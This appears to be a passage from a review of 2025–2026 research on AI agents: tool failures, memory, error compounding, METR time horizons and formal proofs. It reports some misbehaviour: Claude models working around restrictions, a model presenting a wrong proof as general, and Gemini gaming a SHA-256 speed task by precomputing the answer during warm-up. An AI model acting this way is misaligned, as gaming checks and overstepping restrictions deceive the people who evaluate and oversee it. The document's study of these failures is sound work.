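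These comparisons are small and may not use the same tasks throughout. The benchmark has 85 tasks with one function missing, but scores of 8.3%, 27.8% and 33.3% are impossible with 85 tasks. All three are possible with 36 tasks, in which case o3-mini's gain was just two tasks. GPT-4o's agent score is possible with 85 tasks, so its fourfold improvement may compare scores on different sets of tasks. Being able to run code also didn't make larger jobs manageable. The best agent's score fell from 36.5% with one function missing to 9.6% with two.

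### When a tool stops working

An unavailable tool can block an agent even when its plan is sound, unlike a crash, which shows that the agent's own code is wrong. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in this situation with 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions that they could search for and call. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. In one condition, the researchers disabled a function when the agent tried to use it and gave the agent a clear message to try another.

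Disabling a function lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 71.4% to 41.1% and GPT-4o's from 60.5% to 38.4%. All five models in the main test lost between 37% and 45% of their original scores. Larger models scored higher overall but lost a similar share.

Most failures happened because the agent didn't find the alternative. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. When Wang and colleagues put only the functions needed for a question directly in the prompt, disabling a function hurt Qwen 2.5's performance very little. The model could usually switch to another route if it could see one, but it struggled to find one among thousands of functions.

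With every useful function removed, further attempts were wasted because there was no other route. Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. On solvable questions, runs that ended in a wrong answer also took more turns than successful ones.

The models in this test are old, and none was a reasoning model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The agents also had to use the functions supplied. An agent with access to the underlying data could have written its own replacement, much as Lin and Xu's model wrote a program for the polygon problem because no ready-made tool existed.

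### Substitutes and shortcuts

A workaround is legitimate if it achieves the task's purpose within the rules. For example, if one function is unavailable, an agent might get the same data by combining two others. It has then done what the user wanted, and Wang and colleagues give it full credit because they grade only the answer. A shortcut, by contrast, passes the check without achieving the purpose. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had also worked around restrictions they should have respected.

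An automatic check usually can't distinguish a substitute from a shortcut, so evaluators try to remove the shortcuts beforehand. In AutoExperiment, an agent could have passed by copying the results from the paper instead of writing the missing function, so Kim and colleagues deleted all the numerical results from the text. In GSM-Agent, an agent could have searched for the name of the person in the question instead of working out which facts it needed. Zhu and colleagues therefore removed the names from the text of 30% of the documents.

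An answer can still count as correct when the agent hasn't found all the relevant evidence. In GSM-Agent, o3 answered 68.5% of the questions correctly but found every relevant document for only 53%. It therefore got at least 15% of the questions right with incomplete evidence. Some of the missing documents may have been unnecessary, and some of the answers may have been lucky guesses.

One of Lin and Xu's examples has the same problem. The task is to find the largest number λ with a certain property involving the roots of two polynomials. The model found √3 as a candidate from a simple case, tried a few other cases with Python, and then wrote an argument that it presented as a general proof. The answer is correct, but the proof is wrong. It assumes that the real part of a root is positive, although it is −1/2 in the model's own first case. It also concludes that the imaginary part of any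 non-real root must be more than √3 times as large as the real part. But the polynomial z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01, which has the required form, has roots at −1 ± 0.1i, where the imaginary part is only a tenth as large. This solution would get full marks if only the final answer were checked, but if a proof were required, a grader would have to read it and fail the solution.

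## Does memory make an agent better at the next attempt?

An agent normally starts a new run with no record of the previous one, so it may repeat a mistake it had already found and corrected. Notes from earlier runs, one form of memory, could prevent this. Memory also has a more basic use, keeping track of the work within a single long run, and the evidence for that use is much stronger.

### Keeping track of one long task

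Compaction is the usual remedy when a run outgrows the context window. *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) organises compaction around sub-goals, much as a program handles subroutines. The agent sets a sub-goal and keeps the details of that work in its context. When it finishes, it reduces those steps to a summary and returns to the larger goal. At the end of the task it clears this short-term memory, and a separate store keeps whatever might help with later tasks.

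Agents complete far fewer tasks without short-term memory. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 128 smartphone tasks. In one, the agent looks up an apartment in one app, finds a company's address in a second, gets the commute time from a third and writes up the result in a fourth. On a sample of 40 tasks, an agent called M3A solved 13. When the researchers removed its short-term memory, it solved one. When they instead let the model see the whole conversation so far, it solved 21.

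The full history therefore worked better than M3A's usual notes, although long histories have made agents worse in other experiments. The histories here may have been short enough to avoid that problem. The phone tasks take 36 steps on average when done efficiently, and the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a context window of a million tokens.

Agents can also lose track of what they have agreed to do. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, describe a customer who wanted to return three items and exchange a fourth. An ordinary agent confirmed the request and then did neither. Their system, Recuris, keeps a list of open goals and ticks one off only when the shop's software returns a matching receipt. It completed the returns and the exchange. But until Recuris had learned from earlier tasks, it made no measurable difference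 to the success rate of any of the four models they checked.

### How an agent learns from experience

To carry a lesson from one task to the next, an agent has to record what happened, distil a lesson from it, store the lesson, retrieve it at the right time and apply it. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) shows the whole cycle with writing tasks. The agent writes a text, and another model grades it against criteria that the agent cannot see. The record is the text and the grader's comments, such as a comment that the second paragraph lacked language that mixes the senses. The agent distils this into a general rule, to prefer "colors that sound, sounds that taste", and stores it in a file with a general name. Before the next task, it lists its files, opens those that look relevant and writes with their advice in its context window.

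The idea of having an agent learn from a memory of its earlier attempts dates from 2023. An agent called Reflexion wrote a short account of why an attempt had failed and read it before trying the same task again. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and reused them in later tasks.

Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a series of 12 writing tasks of mixed types. With memory and feedback, it averaged 0.78 on the last tasks of each type, compared with 0.52 for the same model with neither. The comparison cannot separate the effect of memory from that of feedback, because the model without memory also got no feedback and so could not learn the grader's criteria. It does show that the agent could turn comments on one text into advice that improved another.

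### What practice can add

A better control gives both agents the same instructions and leaves one with an empty memory. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) did this with two models from 2024. Each model worked through a series of problems and kept notes. Before solving each problem, it looked up three similar earlier problems and its own answers to them, then updated its notes. It never saw the correct answers. The table compares accuracy with a plain prompt, detailed instructions with empty notes, and the same instructions with real notes.

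| Problems | Model | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty notes | Instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

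In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it, and reused it for nearly every later puzzle, while Claude kept doing the arithmetic without a program. The largest gain in the table therefore came from a saved reminder to use a tool, on a task where one program solves every case.

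On the AIME competition problems, Claude's accuracy rose by 33.9 points, but the control showed that 23.4 of those came from the instructions, which also told the model how to run Python. For GPT-4o, the notes added less than a point. Suzgun and colleagues also found that small models gained little, because they produced too few correct solutions to save.

Newer models have learned much more from practice. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 tasks, such as inserting a peg, in which it controlled a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. In the researchers' system, SimplEvo, the model practised each task up to 15 times. After every run, it was told whether it had succeeded, and it rewrote a text file of at most 32 kilobytes with lessons on how to do the task, tell when a step was complete, and recover from errors. The researchers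 then froze the file and tested the model once on each of 510 new scenes. It succeeded in 81.7% of them with the file and 46.7% without it. In both conditions, it also had a short outline of the task that it had written after reviewing one demonstration.

Seven of the 26 tasks used the same layout of objects in practice and in the test, so the model could reuse positions it had written down. That doesn't explain the whole gain, because on 15 tasks that had both familiar and new layouts, success on the new ones rose from 63.1% to 87.5%. On the new layouts, the model found the objects through the cameras, and in a typical run only 11% of its movements ended within a centimetre of a stored position.

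The memory also reduced the tokens used per success from 8.12 million to 2.76 million, not counting practice. In a related test on four difficult tasks, a practice run used about 2.9 million tokens. At that rate, the tokens saved over about eight successes would offset those used in 15 practice runs.

Memory helped GPT-6 Astra much more when the model controlled the robot's movements itself. Its success rate on those four tasks then rose from 15.0% to 47.5%, compared with a rise from 22.5% to 25.0% when it handed the movements to a separate, specially trained program. A lesson such as "approach the hole from above" is of little use to a model that can only start another program and wait for the result.

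Whether memory helps also depends on the model. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a memory system called Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's average progress score from 0.178 to 0.343, but no memory system in the comparison reliably improved Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Memory or just more attempts?

Yao and colleagues gave the model one run per test scene with or without memory, so extra attempts cannot account for the gain. Many other studies let an agent try the same task several times, learn from each failure and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Success would rise in such a test even if the agent learned nothing, for the same reason that pass@k rises with k. The fair comparison is

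gain from memory = share solved in k attempts with memory − share solved in k attempts without it

Agent-S2, which has long-term memory, solved 27.3% of the phone tasks in MemGUI-Bench on the first attempt and 49.2% within three attempts. Liu and colleagues credit long-term memory with this 21.9-point improvement. But T3A, which has no long-term memory, also improved by 19.5 points over three attempts, from 22.7% to 42.2%.

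Agent-S2 and T3A differ in more than memory, so removing memory from one agent is a more informative test. The researchers did this with Agent-S2 on their sample of 40 tasks. The number of tasks it solved rose from 11 to 18 with long-term memory, and from seven to ten without it. Memory probably helped, but the two gains differ by only four tasks.

Yu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent had up to four attempts per task. After each failure, a second model read the record of the attempt and wrote new lessons for the next one. This second model was told that the attempt had failed but could not see the tests.

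| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, ordinary agent | 34.5% |
| Up to four attempts, no learning | 58.6% |
| Up to four attempts, learning from each failure | 60.9% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 26.4 points, but plain retries account for 24.1 of them. That leaves 2.3 points that learning might explain, which is less than the 5.7-point difference between two identical sets of runs.

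Yu and colleagues then measured the share of individual attempts that succeed, which extra attempts can't raise. On the 56 tasks for which the agent had learned a skill, this share rose from 17.4% to 21.9%. The 95% confidence interval for this 4.5-point rise runs from −0.9 to +9.8 points, so there may be no effect. But the lessons clearly helped on one task the researchers studied closely, where 15 of 16 attempts succeeded with them and 7 of 16 without them.

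Poor diagnosis could explain why the average gain was so small. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a plain second attempt raised the success of Qwen3.5-27B on 231 long tasks from 22.5% to 25.1%, but a second attempt with helpful notes raised it to 53.7%. An agent has to work out what went wrong before it can write such notes. Yu and colleagues planted faults in their own memory system and asked a model which of three parts contained the fault. Given only the outcome of the run, the model was right 13% of the time, worse than if it had always named the same part. A detailed record of what the memory had done at each step raised this to 65%.

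Recuris did much better when it carried lessons to different tasks. It learned from failures on 16 tasks in τ²-Retail, a benchmark in which agents serve an online shop's customers. Yu and colleagues then tested nine versions of the resulting memory on 86 other tasks, with four attempts per task in every condition. Average success per attempt was 54.1% without lessons and between 63.1% and 71.5% with eight of the nine versions. The ninth never reached the agent because of a fault. Shop tasks share tools, rules and typical mistakes, so one lesson can apply many times, whereas the tasks in Terminal-Bench have little in common. Lessons made no clear difference on airline bookings, where agents already solved at least 73% of the test tasks.

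The same memory also helped stronger models that had no part in writing it. Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9% on τ²-Retail. That figure is probably a little high because it covers all the tasks, including 28 that the researchers had used to write or screen the lessons.

Retries add less if the agent rarely chooses to use them. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) reports retries separately from first tries. Agents with memory retried between 11% and 35% of their failures, which raised their success rates by 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points. Final success rates ranged from 32.8% to 57.8% across the groups, so most of the difference between groups came from the first try.

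### The same answers in fewer steps

Memory can save work even when it doesn't make success more likely. Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, gave agents five attempts at each task, with or without notes from earlier attempts. Notes that listed facts, such as the names of the tables in a database, had no detectable effect on accuracy but shortened runs by 19% to 26% on three of the four benchmarks. With these notes, later attempts at the database questions skipped listing the tables 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 4% to 5% without notes. Command-line tasks, where the agents had little to reuse, showed no similar saving.

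Another kind of note was a reflection on what had gone wrong, as in Reflexion. When the agent made five ordinary attempts, the gains in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But reflection clearly helped on two benchmarks when the agent explored a tree of possible next steps and a separate model scored each one. Li and Tao suggest this was because the scoring model discarded steps that followed bad advice. Each benchmark had fewer than 90 questions, so the experiment could have missed gains of a few points.

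Combining the two kinds of note worked worse than using reflections alone. The reflections contained step-by-step plans, which the agent followed even when it could have used the stored facts to skip a step.

Physical robots have shown similar savings. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a robot pressed a button in ten out of ten trials both before and after it built up a set of skills, but its average time fell from 17.7 minutes to 9.1. The time it took to fold a towel hardly changed.

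### How memory makes agents worse

Stored experience can help or mislead an agent. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on AI research tasks that last two to twelve hours, such as making a program run faster. They stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways. One agent kept everything it had learned, while the other started from the same half-finished solution with the notes, history and code comments erased. They then compared the next version each agent saved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

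Experience improved the next version for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 and 0.145. Agents avoided known dead ends and kept settings they had already tuned. Less often, they held on to a wrong conclusion reached too early, or kept refining a mediocre solution when a different approach would have been better. This design may understate that harm, because a fresh agent needs time to get oriented, and a single saved version doesn't show whether the fresh agent's approach would have done better after several more hours.

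Lessons from other research tasks were less dependable. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task, then attempted other tasks of the same type three times with the file and three times without it. With the file, the average score rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.063 for GPT-5.5, barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (+0.001), and fell by 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking results and undoing failed changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none.

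A lesson that helps on one task can fail on another. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to save results for reuse, and it spent six rounds applying this to a task where the inputs rarely repeated, so the bookkeeping slowed the program. Gemini's case was worse. It wrote down a trick in its notes as a recommendation, then used it on a task about speeding up SHA-256, a standard cryptographic calculation. The program computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timer was running. Gemini's best score rose by 0.620, but the calculation was no faster.

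An agent can also relearn a mistaken rule after it is deleted. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a tool never works and avoids it in later runs. The records of those runs then contain no successful use of the tool, so if someone deletes the rule, the agent may read the records and reach the same conclusion again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

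The proposed remedy is to keep the raw records and write new advice for each task, discarding it afterwards. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the same comparison, an older method called ExpeL, which stores insights from past runs, cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate on simulated household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2% but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%.

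This remedy is consistent with the research-task experiment, in which short lessons worked better than access to all the files from the earlier run. The remedy and the lessons both give the agent short advice, but they differ in whether the agent writes it once for all later tasks or anew for each task.

Even correct lessons can hurt an agent's performance if they appear at the wrong time. Yu and colleagues tested an agent with and without a set of shop skills. Without stored skills, it completed 82.0% of the tasks. With the same set of skills, it completed 83.6% when the harness supplied the single relevant skill just before the agent changed an order, but 65.6% when all the tool skills were in view on every turn and the model chose among them.

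Many agents also have to decide for themselves which past answers were good enough to save, and they tend to rate their own work too highly. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect on a large set of database questions. An agent without memory answered 52.4% correctly, and one that graded its own memories answered 54.0%. Correcting the inflated grades without using the true answers raised accuracy to 56.9%.

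Self-assessment worked better for the robot, perhaps because the model could see what had happened through the cameras. Yao and colleagues compared the last 20 runs in each condition on four tasks with varied layouts. The robot succeeded in 35% of runs without the lessons file, 80% when the model judged its own practice runs, and 95% when it learned their true outcomes.

### Can an agent learn on the job?

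In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that current models lack the ability to keep learning on the job, which helps make people valuable at work. An employee may be of little use at first, but over months they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. A model can adapt during a session but loses what it has learned when the session ends. Patel doubts that written notes can fill the gap. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one play from the teacher's written notes on what went wrong.

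The opposing view is that notes and long contexts are enough. A million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages, more than most people read when they start a job, and an agent can look up anything that doesn't fit. Yu and colleagues conclude from their results that practice can improve a model's external memory instead of its weights.

The experiments show that notes can produce real improvement. GPT-6 Astra got much better at physical tasks by rewriting a text file, and its lessons worked on layouts it had never seen. On the four difficult robot tasks, short notes worked about as well as keeping every earlier run in one long conversation (success rates of 47.5% and 45.0%) and used about half as many tokens.

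But Yao and colleagues also found a good example of Patel's saxophone problem. They gave GPT-6 Astra's notes to a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose success rate rose from 0.8% to 13.1%. One reason it didn't rise further is that DeepSeek often set the gripper to the width of the object, so it touched the object without squeezing it. GPT-6 Astra almost always closed the gripper fully when lifting, and had never written this down because it had never needed to. An agent that reads its own notes still has the habits it got from training, but it can't learn a new habit from notes that don't describe it.

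Patel's argument also concerns months of work, and these experiments are much shorter. The robot practised each task at most 15 times, and Gallego's agent wrote 12 texts. In the best series of updates to Recuris, success on the test tasks rose to 71.5% after two rounds but fell to 63.4% by the end. Eight accepted updates added 51 skills to the memory, revised two and removed none. An agent whose notes only grow might eventually run into trouble, as would an employee who never discarded an outdated rule.

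## Do errors pile up over a long task, or do agents correct them?

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a task of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. With e for the chance of an error per step and n for the number of steps,

chance of success = (1 − e)^n

At 500 steps, the chance is below 1%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this formula since 2023 to argue that language models are unsuited to long outputs. In his version, a step is a single token, and e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance of staying correct then shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

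The formula assumes that e is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that nothing can undo an error. It suits tasks such as writing out the moves of the Tower of Hanoi without tools, where one wrong move makes the whole list wrong. In most other work, errors are clearly not permanent. If they were, a model would need an error rate below about 1 in 185,000 per token to have an even chance of a correct answer after 128,000 tokens. A model can notice a wrong line in its reasoning and replace it, and an agent can also see the results of its actions. The agent that fixed the Django bug succeeded even though eight of its test executions failed.

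### What repair changes

Suppose the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error is then e(1 − r), so

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

The table shows the results for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Errors repaired | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
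| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can do tasks ten times as long, but its success rate still declines exponentially with task length. Repairing 99% multiplies the length of the tasks it can do by ten again.

This formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to catch every error, catches it before it does lasting damage, and never breaks correct work while looking for faults. Real repair rates depend heavily on whether the agent can check its work. In the 2026 tests by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about three-quarters of its wrong answers to logic problems that were easy to check. Under the formula, that rate would let it complete tasks almost four times as long. On expert questions that it couldn't check, revision barely helped. Coding agents in the 2025 experiments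 by Kim and colleagues could see their programs crash, but they got fewer than half of the crashed programs working.

The formula also assumes that repairs take no extra steps. Suppose instead that each repair takes m steps, which can go wrong in the same way. The average length of the task then grows from n steps to n / (1 − erm). If the agent repairs 90% of its errors and each repair takes ten steps, an error rate of 1% makes the task about 10% longer, while an error rate of 10% makes it ten times as long. At slightly over 11%, the agent creates new errors as fast as it fixes old ones, and the average length grows without limit. A fairly small improvement in accuracy could therefore allow an agent that was stuck making repairs to finish with few extra steps.

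### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out a long task when they don't have to plan it. They gave each model a table of words and numbers, told it at each turn which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total of the matching numbers.

Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step barely changes the score on a short test, but it doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. Scores on short tasks can therefore level off while the length of tasks that models can complete keeps growing quickly.

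However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the history was the only cause, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in it. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the history contained more of them, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply.

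This is a bigger problem for the repair formula than for LeCun's, which treats the task as lost after one error. An agent that repairs a mistake usually still has the failed attempt in its context window, where it may make another mistake more likely. Reasoning seems to prevent most of this on simple addition. It may not do so for an agent with 50 failed commands in its history, since agents in experiments by Li, Ming and colleagues often did worse as their histories grew.

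### Measuring tasks in human time

Steps are a poor unit for comparing agents, because one agent may write a whole program in a single action while another takes twenty. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

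Agents attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

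An agent can take many steps within a run, so its horizon already includes the benefit of noticing and fixing mistakes by itself. METR describes a typical several-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A thousand separate one-hour problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could do them in parallel.

The horizon measures how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the task, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

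The longest 50% horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, which METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgment.

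If an agent were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, a rise in its horizon from one hour to 12 would mean that its chance of failure per hour of human work had fallen from 50% to about 6%. The agent could be making fewer errors or repairing more of them. Halving the error rate has the same effect on the horizon as halving the share of errors that go unrepaired, so it's impossible to tell from the horizon alone which has improved.

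### Does an agent's success have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the idea of a constant failure rate in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord's model is the compounding formula with human time in place of steps:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's chance of failing were the same in every minute of a task, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon (32%), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that this pattern fitted METR's early data fairly well, and suggested that a long task may consist of many smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task.

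In the same data, people's performance seemed to decline less with task length than the formula implies. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

The ratio of the two horizons gives a simple test of the model on later agents. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions, which includes several other ways of fitting the data.

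| Agent and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | any | | 32% |
| GPT-5, METR's original figures | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10% |
| Same, if it had never failed a task under 15 minutes | 9 h | over 2 h | at least 22% |
| Same, corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 17% |
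| Same, with that correction and a Weibull curve | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 18% |

All the ratios are well below a third. The 10% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is probably too low, because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks and METR's curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower along its whole length. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. With the corrections, the ratio is closer to a fifth.

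The Weibull curve in the last row generalizes Ord's by letting the failure rate change with the length of the task. A ratio of 18% means that the failure rate per minute halves each time the task becomes eight times as long. By Ord's reasoning about people, this could mean that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern without any recovery. Suppose Ord's model is right for each task, but the agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. The failure rate seems to fall with length because most successes on the longer tasks come from the half the agent is better at.

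Repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, so it succeeded roughly half the time on tasks of about that length. According to METR, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance at every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

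In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern when they reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. They calculated that this would happen in only about 60% of cases if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

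Random slips that pile up over a long task are a poor explanation for many of the failures. An agent that failed through bad luck would sometimes succeed, but these agents often fail one task every time and succeed every time at another of the same length. Errors may still compound within a task, but at a rate that varies greatly between tasks. Better recovery from occasional slips would help most on tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. To complete a task it always fails, an agent has to find a different approach or notice a mistake it makes every time.

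The choice between Ord's formula and METR's usual curve matters most for people who need high reliability. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about ten minutes under Ord's formula and about 20 seconds under METR's curve. Neither figure is trustworthy. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

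### How precise are the horizons?

The main weakness of the measurements before November 2026 was the shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26.

As a result, the estimates for the best models were very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. By May, METR had warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. It added longer tasks later, in November.

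Changing the set of tasks can also change the trend. With the January set, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that made little difference, as o3's horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

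A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the tasks were public, and when METR left those out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a few optimisation tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

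The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set probably have times that are too high. Correcting for this could reduce Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure about the size of the effect.

METR, however, uses only the times of people who succeeded, which makes a task that many people fail look easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

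The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also not always represent equal increases in ability. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task adds the same difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, which gave better predictions for tasks they had held back. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold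 increases.

METR's data also count against a constant failure rate. By Ord's formula, which assumes one, an agent with a ten-minute horizon should succeed at 87% of two-minute tasks and only 13% of half-hour ones. But tasks across that range were about equally hard for AI models, so something other than length must have determined which ones they could do.

The flat stretch mostly affects the estimates for older models, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track real differences in ability on these software tasks, even where its minutes and hours are misleading.

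That agreement may not last as the tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks that take people up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time in the same way beyond that. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from days to weeks after only a small improvement in the models. If it rises more steeply, even a large improvement might barely lengthen them.

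## What have agents achieved with days of work and a goal that can be checked?

In 2026, teams of agents finished some projects that mathematicians had expected to take years. The clearest examples are formalizations, which are human proofs rewritten so that a proof checker such as Lean can verify them. The rewritten proof must include the steps that human proofs skip because experts find them obvious, and it must define every object it mentions.

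### Two theorems, three runs

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents completed a proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a later run in which a larger team with a newer model proved the theorem again.

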